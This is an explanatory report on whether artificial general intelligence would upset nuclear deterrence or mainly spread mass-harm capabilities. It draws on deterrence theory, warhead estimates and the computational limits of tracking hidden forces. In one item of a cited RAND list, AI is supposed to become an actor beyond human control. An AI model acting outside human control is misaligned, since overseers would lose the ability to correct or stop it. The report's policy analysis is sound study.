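# Does artificial general intelligence alter the nuclear balance, or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors?

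## The question, its two answers and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs most important cognitive tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Analysts of international security disagree about what it would do to nuclear deterrence, in which nuclear-armed states refrain from attacking one another because each could destroy the other's cities in reply. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, presents the dispute as a choice between two outcomes. Either AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance, or it will mainly "democratize" destructive capabilities, putting them within reach of many more people.

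The balance view is that advanced AI would substantially weaken or end nuclear deterrence between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a stark version of this view. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe his argument in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, superintelligent AI would find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, and that a state with weaker AI could not deploy countermeasures fast enough. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Washington Times (2025) that a rival with superintelligence might invent a new missile defence or a way to see submarines through the ocean.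 These are all projections about machines that nobody has built, and they depend on separate assumptions about sensors, factories and time.

The spread view is that advanced AI's main security effect is to give more actors the means of mass harm. The political scientist James Fearon makes the case most directly. He expects mutual vulnerability to survive, because a disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test beforehand. He thinks the larger danger is terrorism by individuals, small groups and groups loosely tied to states. If AGI let people anywhere design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He also worries about "mass subversion", or influence campaigns that wear away the trust a society needs to act together. He describes this ranking of dangers as a guess.

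Both camps draw on a list that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, explained it to a US Senate subcommittee the following month:

- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first.
- It might shift the balance of global power more gradually, as some militaries and economies adopt it better than others.
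- It might serve as a "malicious mentor" that walks non-experts through the making of dangerous weapons.
- It might become an actor in its own right, beyond human control.
- The race to build it might itself bring on a war, through misjudgement of what a rival has or is about to have.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. Showing that such a weapon could also prevent nuclear retaliation would take further argument. Fearon thinks two items on the list, the wonder weapon and the shift in global power, are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He wants more attention paid to empowered non-experts and, to a lesser degree, to instability. He takes no position on AI as an independent actor.

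### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by making the outcome look too harmful or too uncertain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have it, a first strike is suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, put it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Deterrence therefore depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive a first strike.

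Deterrence also has limits that have nothing to do with AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Such threats work when a state's own territory or its government's survival is at risk. So a country with a large lead in AI could win one proxy war after another while every nuclear deterrent stayed intact.

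States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or moving them. Silos are underground launch tubes that are hard to destroy but fixed in place, so an enemy knows where to aim. Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months; most analysts regard them as the hardest force to find. Aircraft are vulnerable on the ground but can scatter to other airfields or stay in the air. A state with all three kinds of force has a "triad", and an attacker has to defeat every part of it at about the same time. Some states also put missiles on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that survive by moving and hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China rely on them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in the same 80,000 Hours interview that the United States has none because the sight of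 nuclear weapons on public roads was politically unacceptable.

Leaders who fear losing the missiles in their silos may feel pressed to fire first. A single missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. One answer is launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason, and China appears to be building a similar system. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Like the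 Russian and American systems, the Chinese one seems to combine satellites with ground radar, so that two independent methods confirm an attack before anyone orders a reply.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Well-hidden submarines strengthen it because their owner can safely wait. Launch on warning has a mixed effect. An attacker can no longer expect to destroy the missiles in their silos, but the defender's leaders have only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

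### Who has what

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest awaited dismantling. Of the stockpiled warheads, about 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | Forces that carry them |
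|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, 13 submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo-based missiles, 14 submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, 6 submarines, 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines, 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines |
| India | 190 | perhaps 12 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, a young submarine force |
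| Pakistan | 170 | none | Aircraft, land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | none | Aircraft, land-based missiles, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | none | Land-based missiles |

These are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

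An attacker's task differs greatly from one row to the next. Britain's only nuclear force is its submarines, and it normally has one at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. An enemy who could find that boat and also hit the ones in port would disarm the country. Against Russia, the same enemy would have to hit silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers at about the same time. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack would face different targets from an attack late in a crisis, after crews had loaded and dispersed the weapons. There is therefore no single nuclear balance for AI to alter. AI could undermine the deterrent of a state with few weapons without ending deterrence between the United States and Russia, so any claim about AI and deterrence needs to specify which states it concerns.

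### Three ways to cancel retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways to take away an enemy's second strike. One is to destroy the weapons before their owner uses them. Attacks aimed at nuclear weapons rather than cities are called counterforce, and one that eliminated all of an enemy's nuclear forces would be a disarming first strike, or in older jargon a "splendid first strike". The attacker would need to know where every submarine and mobile launcher is.

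Instead of targeting the weapons, the attacker can disable nuclear command and control, the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order nuclear use. These networks already use AI. Kristensen and Korda say it is used mainly for support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, but because of secrecy this is more an assumption than a finding.

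The third way is to intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker could combine all three by destroying the weapons it can find, delaying the order to fire the rest and shooting down any that are still launched. No single method would then have to be perfect, but the combined plan would have more parts that can fail.

### Four meanings of "altering the balance"

People who ask whether AI will alter the nuclear balance may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

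In the most extreme case, retaliation becomes impossible. One state can then threaten another with nuclear attack without fearing retaliation; Goldstein and Salib imagine it demanding tribute or annexing large parts of the globe. Most of the alarming claims about AI and deterrence are about this case, but its boundary is imprecise. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* requires only that the attacker destroy almost all of the enemy's weapons and avoid "unacceptable damage" in return, and leaders judge for themselves what damage is unacceptable.

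A milder outcome is damage limitation, in which retaliation still comes but does less harm. A defence that stopped nine in ten of the roughly 40 warheads on Britain's patrolling submarine would be a major technical success, but four would still get through, each with a yield of around 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Whether damage limitation alters the nuclear balance depends on how much an attacker is willing to lose. Fearon accepts that AGI could reduce the expected damage if the retaliating state left its forces unchanged, but expects that state to adapt them.

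The ability to retaliate could also survive everywhere while the world becomes more dangerous, because states race to protect their forces and behave worse in crises. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes roughly this position. He argues that advanced AI will "accelerate and distort" deterrence without abolishing it, since the tools that help find forces also help hide them, through decoys, faked imagery and corrupted data. Goldstein and Salib describe some defences that frightened governments might adopt, such as letting more people order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. Such measures would preserve retaliation but raise the risk of an accidental war. These dangers could arise even if the AI does not work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection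 by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

Finally, more states might acquire nuclear weapons. This would change the balance by adding new deterrent relationships, but it would happen because AI had spread a destructive capability, which is the spread view's mechanism. Fearon himself includes this possibility, suggesting that AGI might begin to open up access to nuclear or at least radiological weapons for both states and non-state groups. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman asks what would follow if South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, obtained AI good enough to track North Korea's launchers and hit them with conventional missiles. In that case, the spread of a capability to one more state would also change the balance, by weakening North Korea's nuclear deterrent.

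So the two views are compatible, and some people hold both. The Washington Times reported that Hendrycks expressed worry about both the loss of second-strike forces and rogue actors in the same interview. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, forecasts in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI will make biological attacks dramatically easier. He also warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. The evidence for the two views barely overlaps, so refuting one does not refute the other. To show that AI threatens deterrence, one has to show that it can defeat the best-protected forces of a wealthy state that is trying to stop it. To show that AI spreads destructive capabilities, one can assume a much less capable system and a much weaker adversary, but one has to explain how a small group gets from good instructions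 to a working weapon.

### What counts as AGI

The editors of the September 2025 collection did not define AGI, and the contributors chose their own definitions. Sarah Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan autonomously across many domains, and expects it to arrive fully in 15 to 30 years. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself without human help, and does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Brundage prefers to avoid the term, but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Fearon deliberately uses the term for everything from present-day language models to superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable tasks.

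Superintelligence is a further step. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use the term for a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. Much of the case for the balance view assumes a system roughly this capable. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, for example, describes a scenario in which the US government automates its military research and leaps years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. The malicious mentor in the spread view needs only to be a patient and accurate tutor. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they are picturing different systems, and the dangers in the spread view could arrive well before those in the balance view.

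In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They are weaker at open-ended research, where people still choose most of the questions and catch many of the mistakes. AGI has existed for years by Fearon's broad usage but has not arrived by Mueller's, because AI helps build its successors faster but does not yet build them by itself. Brundage's deadline is still a year away.

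## Deterrence theory: whether a lead in AI could free a state from retaliation

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon asks what AGI would have to do to reverse the changes that nuclear weapons brought to international politics. He reasons from deterrence theory, which economists and political scientists developed during the Cold War to understand threats between states that can destroy each other. The theory concerns what leaders will risk, and for what, and has little to do with sensors or submarines.

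### Why strength buys less against a nuclear state

Fearon begins with a point from the economist Thomas Schelling. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army, so a country that is losing on every front can still destroy the winner's cities. Schelling thought this change was more important than the size of the explosions, which people tend to associate with the nuclear revolution.

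Even a small nuclear power is therefore dangerous to invade, provided that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Swarms of AI-guided drones would not change this. They might destroy the defending army faster, but the defender's leaders would then also reach the point of having nothing left to lose by retaliating sooner.

Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a weaker side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy makes the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that such contests depend on a "balance of nerves". If they are right, a country that used AGI to multiply its economy or its conventional forces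 would gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or to dictate to it on vital matters.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Fearon argues that North Korea can now deter an invasion without an ally. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea at about a thousandfold, yet the two countries have little power to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes.

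The North Korean example shows that a poor state can resist vastly richer ones, but it does not show how much of that resistance comes from nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006. Nobody had invaded it in the five decades before that, when it had an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Fearon himself mentions Seoul's exposure to conventional missiles in a footnote.

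Fearon's claim also allows for AI to matter in war. He thinks the balance of interests becomes at least as important as the conventional balance of power. Early users of AI could still take land from non-nuclear states, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. They could also take marginal territory that a nuclear state would not risk its cities to keep. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

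A textbook simplification reduces the auction to one inequality. Suppose that a state would lose V by backing down and C in a nuclear war, and that its opponent will give way unless war breaks out first. The state should stand firm as long as p × C is less than V, where p is the probability of war. The highest risk worth running is therefore V/C, a ratio that does not include national income. Losing power might be nearly as bad for Kim Jong Un as nuclear war, which would put his V/C close to 1. An American president would lose far less by leaving Kim in place than by losing Los Angeles, so the president's V/C is close to 0.

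Real leaders do not know these values and cannot control the risk precisely, but the inequality helps show where each objection to Fearon applies. A state with a lead in AI might make demands so small that V is low for its victim, or it might reduce the C that it expects to suffer itself. The lead might also change what leaders believe about V and C, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

### Demands too small to fight over

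Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that builds it first will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AGI does threaten deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins the race, because states that fear losing their arsenals will take desperate measures to keep them usable. For example, a weaker state could hide a stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to set them all off at once, hoping to cause a nuclear winter that would ruin the attacker too. Missile defence could not stop this, because the warheads would not need to be launched. However, climate scientists attribute nuclear winter mainly to soot from burning cities, so explosions in an empty region might not cause one.

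Even if nuclear deterrence stayed intact, it would leave much unprotected, as the invasion of Ukraine showed. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the AI race while deterrence held, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend itself.

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a state with a large enough lead could use "salami-slicing", taking what it wants in pieces too small to justify a nuclear war. For example, the United States might use conventional superiority around Taiwan, along with propaganda, to convince Chinese leaders that a war was unwinnable. The leading state could also widen the gap through deniable attacks on a rival's factories and military research. Because little is at stake at each step, the victim never has a good reason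 to run a large risk.

The essay concedes that nobody can tell in advance where a demand stops being small. That point may depend on a leader's fear of losing power, on domestic politics or on personal honour. A victim who expects more demands will also judge the first by everything likely to follow, which raises V. To make small demands safely, the attacker would need AI that could predict or manipulate foreign leaders. The essay tentatively forecasts that AI persuasion will work very well on unaided people, but less well on leaders whose own AI advisers check the arguments. Fearon grants that highly effective mind control would defeat deterrence, but he calls the idea of an AI that could make huge majorities believe anything "fanciful".

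The essay argues more broadly that nuclear deterrence only gives states that trail in AI more time. China can probably use that time to develop its own AI and protect its arsenal. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade with others. In the long run, these states would lose their independence as their economies became obsolete, even if nobody attacked them. The essay cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, since it collapsed partly under the cost of an arms race with a richer rival.

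The precedent supports only half the claim, because the Soviet state fell but its arsenal passed to Russia. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on matters the Russians care about. North Korea has been economically backward for decades but has kept both its weapons and its government. However, the essay's scenario includes self-replicating factories, which would produce a far larger gap than any of these, and one that kept growing. Whether a state without AI could keep its deterrent through such a period depends on how much it costs to keep its weapons hidden. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoy vehicles and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

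### Two cities or twenty

Damage limitation would lower C, the cost of a nuclear war to the attacker. Winter-Levy describes two positions among specialists on how much this would matter. Most academic theorists believe in assured destruction, the view that once a state can be sure of destroying a few enemy cities, the exact size of its surviving force hardly matters. On this view, a strike that eliminated 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the United States. Advocates of damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They add that an adversary who expects America to suffer less will find American threats more believable.

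Suppose an attacker values its goal as highly as one of its own cities. If a nuclear war would destroy twenty of its cities, it should accept at most a 5 per cent risk of war. If AI improved targeting and missile defence enough to cut the expected loss to two cities, it should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. So if advocates of damage limitation are right, AI could make a state much bolder without giving it a disarming first strike. Believers in assured destruction would object to measuring the value of a goal in cities, because they think no goal short of national survival is worth losing even one.

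How many warheads survive a 90 per cent effective strike also depends on the size of the victim's arsenal. By Kristensen and Korda's estimates, such a strike would leave Russia about 180 of its deployed warheads and China 62 of its whole stockpile. North Korea would have six left. If a missile defence then had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the six, independently of the others, there would still be a 47 per cent chance that at least one got through, assuming North Korea could launch them all. Whether that passes Pimpale's test of avoiding "unacceptable damage" depends on who is judging. Someone who believes in damage limitation could call a 47 per cent chance of losing a city a great improvement on the near-certain loss of several, while someone who believes in assured destruction would call it prohibitive.

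Better technical analysis cannot resolve this dispute, because the judgement is political. It varies with the stakes and the leader, and technology might change it too. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that AI systems can be restored from backups, so an AI in charge of a country might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side. The author replied that human leaders might also care less about protecting civilians once their economies no longer needed workers. Both points are speculative, but they show that Fearon's argument assumes leaders fear losing their cities.

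Fearon doubts that a leader who merely had better odds would launch a first strike outside a crisis, since few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about crises, in which a side with better odds might be tempted to strike first if it feared that the other was about to. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. That restraint is only modest evidence about the future, because the United States then had a small stock of bombs that only aircraft could deliver, so its leaders never had the option of a quick and complete victory.

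### Gaining an advantage faster than a rival can respond

Fearon expects threatened states to protect their forces, and his argument depends on their doing so in time. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, it opens a "window of vulnerability" in which an attacker might succeed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. If the United States had fielded a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, each innovation came slowly enough for the other side to respond.

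Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that the United States could currently adapt its nuclear forces fast enough if AI greatly sped up science and an adversary found new ways to defeat them. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The three therefore propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, though they acknowledge that this could start an arms race. All of them have ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and they want a larger role for such laboratories, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

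Many countermeasures also take less than a decade. A government can cover a road or change a patrol route much faster than it can build a submarine. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines being found at sea could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Attackers face delays too. Even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, allowed three years for construction. Armed forces also have to test new equipment, revise their plans and rehearse before they can rely on it.

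An attacker could probably move fastest by analysing data it already has. Winter-Levy thinks the United States holds more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. If AI learned to find mobile launchers in that material, a rival would see no change. But filling an ocean with sensors or building a national missile defence would be visible for years, giving the rival time to react. The greatest danger may therefore come from improvements in software rather than from new machines, because the rival would not know it needed to respond.

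A secret advantage has limited uses, however. To coerce a rival with it, a state would have to reveal that it could find the rival's launchers, and the rival could then hide them better. Keeping the advantage secret helps only a government that intends to attack or wants private confidence in a crisis, and that government would be risking its cities on a method it had never been able to fully test.

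The size of the lead matters as well as its speed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one that was only slightly behind. They think large leads may not last, partly because followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs or steal its models. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five would stop the best-resourced state spies. But if AI systems can find much more efficient ways to train their successors, a small lead could grow into a large one. They leave open which effect will be stronger.

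Adaptation has drawbacks even when it succeeds. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and commanders who send fewer signals to give an enemy less to intercept are harder to reach in an emergency. Winter-Levy also expects states to build more warheads and decoys, which would cost money and deepen mutual distrust.

### Attacking a rival's AI before it is ready

False beliefs about a rival's AI could start a war as easily as true ones. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller identifies preventive attack as the path to war most closely linked to the AI race. A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before a threat matures, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines, AI models or the researchers who build them. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat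 in the race might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941, when they began a disastrous war. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it.

Nuclear weapons would discourage the largest attacks of this kind. Crippling the American AI industry would take extensive bombing, and the attacker would fear a nuclear reply. A cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might not be serious enough to provoke a nuclear response, and the victim might not know whom to blame. But Mueller does not think such attacks are inevitable. China might be content to let American companies make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case spying would serve it better than sabotage. He also observes that leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise, and that wars between states have been especially rare in the past 80 years.

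Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, think sabotage could be a source of stability. In Delaney's reconstruction of their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, great powers will fear for their survival if one of them develops superintelligence alone, so the others will use force to stop it, through cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, starts from the premise that a race for dominance through AI endangers all states. The three call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They hope that governments which expect sabotage will not race.

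The analogy is loose, because nuclear deterrence concerns an act that everyone can recognise. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman recalls how British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a government might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Mueller adds that states became vulnerable to nuclear missiles because physics makes missile defence hard, not by choice. The American AI industry is large, mostly private and full of spare capacity, so deliberately keeping it vulnerable would be difficult.

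The proposal also depends on a belief that Fearon disputes, that a rival's superintelligence could take away a country's nuclear deterrent. If it could not, falling behind would be harmful but survivable, and risking a war over data centres would make little sense.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present the AI race, as its supporters see it, as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 to account for the risk of catastrophe. The scores only rank the outcomes, and the ranking stays the same, so a country whose rival is racing still does better to race, scoring 1 instead of 0. But if, as Fearon argues, a secure arsenal protects the country that stays out, its score could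 rise from 0 to above 1, and staying out would become the better choice even against a rival who races.

None of this helps unless governments believe it. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war or coercion. He recognises that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it, and that they shape opinion more than the US government does.

### Whether a faster and more open race would be safer

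In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the period before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, developed by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which steps one state takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe, especially when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Between 1945 and 1962, the Americans and Soviets were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI may create even more uncertainty, since progress is hidden in data and code and there are no missiles to count. Kreps concludes that a quick and fairly open path to AGI would be safer than a slow and secretive one. AGI could then help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals who shared such forecasts would misread each other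 less often.

Kreps's conclusion depends on her assumption of moderate openness, in which governments and companies can see one another's test results and computing capacity. She admits that a state which opens up while its rival hides may lose by it, and that governments relying on the same flawed models could make the same mistakes. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies to cut corners on safety. A short run-up to AGI also leaves rivals less time to protect their weapons, which is the adaptation that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. Kreps recommends both speed and openness, but speed would hinder this adaptation and openness would help it.

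Rehman argues that doubt about the nuclear balance can provoke arms racing and aggressive spying, but can also restrain a leader who is unsure whether a first strike would work. An AI forecast that correctly showed a rival's forces to be vulnerable would remove that restraint, so more certainty is not always safer. Kreps's remedy works best if Fearon is right about the facts and leaders do not yet know it.

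Deterrence theory can explain what follows if an arsenal is secure, but whether it is secure depends on physics, engineering and the habits of the crews who operate it. Fearon complains that people who let AGI do anything the laws of physics allow can always invent another threat. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. But he does some of this himself. Faced with a perfect missile defence, he suggests smuggling small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country as traffickers smuggle drugs, and when he imagines an AGI that could detect every smuggler, he replies only that this "would really be something". Imagined weapons and countermeasures cannot settle whether an arsenal is secure. That requires evidence about which tasks no computer could perform, however intelligent, and how hard the others are.

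## Limits of computation and prediction

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, thinks some tasks in a disarming first strike would be too hard for any computer. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he bases this claim on theoretical computer science, the study of how much computation a problem requires on any possible machine. If he is right, even a superintelligence could not reliably find every nuclear weapon that a careful enemy had hidden. James Fearon broadly agrees, though his argument relies more on missing information and on how much can go wrong in a military operation.

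Geist disputes a hope that is older than modern AI. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. In a 2025 review of Geist's book, also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University traces this idea from the 1991 Gulf War to recent warnings that AI will expose submarines and mobile launchers. New military computers and networks have repeatedly disappointed their buyers, which Geist attributes to mathematics rather than immature technology.

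### Why the possible explanations multiply

His argument centres on sensor fusion, which means combining data from many sensors into one estimate of where things are. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 missile launchers that look alike. Clouds hide them for an hour, and the next satellite photographs 20 launchers in new positions. If a spy has reported that certain launchers in the first picture are decoys, analysts need to find those decoys in the second, and there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair the launchers across the two pictures.

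A problem can have a large number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. Standard methods quickly find the best pairing between two pictures without checking every possibility. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) explains that matching three or more sets of measurements at once, such as those from three pictures, is in general "NP-hard". A method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly could also solve thousands of other very difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. They call a problem intractable when the work grows so fast with its size that better computers barely help.

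If each extra object doubles the work, for example, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more objects in the same time. The enemy can cancel that gain by adding ten decoys. Geist thinks the problem may be intractable even for quantum computers. The best general quantum search method cuts the number of steps to its square root, which in this example would double the number of objects the computer could handle.

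Real data are messier, because sensors miss some objects and report others that are not there. The number of possible explanations then grows exponentially with the number of observations, according to *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (2013). Extra sensors can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but Geist argues that the observations they add increase the work faster than anyone can add computing power. The attacker also needs an answer before the launchers move again, so even a sound method is useless if it takes too long.

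*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, covers limits from the laws of physics as well as from computational complexity, as Fearon notes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The two kinds of limit reinforce each other. For example, ten pictures of 20 launchers allow about 10^165 possible sets of tracks. Even if checking each set used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit of memory, checking them all would take far more energy than the observable universe contains. Any intelligence would therefore need shortcuts, and the dispute is about how good those shortcuts are.

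### Data from an enemy who wants to mislead

Geist also argues that even with unlimited computing power, an analyst would need a theory about which data to ignore, because sensors develop faults and enemies plant false reports. Lin explains that the data cannot fully supply this theory, because any evidence for it might be false too. A faster computer using the wrong theory would still reach the wrong answer.

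AI could help the hiding side exploit this weakness. Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) that deception might turn out to be AI's "killer app" in war. Geist's book develops the idea into what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Çise Karadeniz (2025), in another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, counts them among the book's most inventive ideas.

Geist and six co-authors returned to the subject in a 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they imagine software that would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, send fake radio traffic and move real forces while satellites were out of view. It might also reveal a few real forces on purpose to add to the confusion. The hider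 only has to present more possible targets than the attacker can sort through in time.

The defender also knows more about its own forces than the attacker does. Lin points out that the defender can test countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker must plan without knowing what they will be.

### How good an approximate answer can be

A problem that is intractable in its hardest cases may be easier in the cases that arise on real battlefields. Lin, who admires Geist's book, raises this objection to it. If designers know enough about the terrain and the enemy's habits to be sure that the worst case will never arise, their system may work well. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI because the theory's results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems that grow without limit.

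That objection is strong for problems that arise in nature, because no one chose them to be difficult. An enemy can look for hard cases on purpose, and a fog-of-war machine would do that. But trucks need roads and fuel, and crews need orders, which limits the problems an enemy can create.

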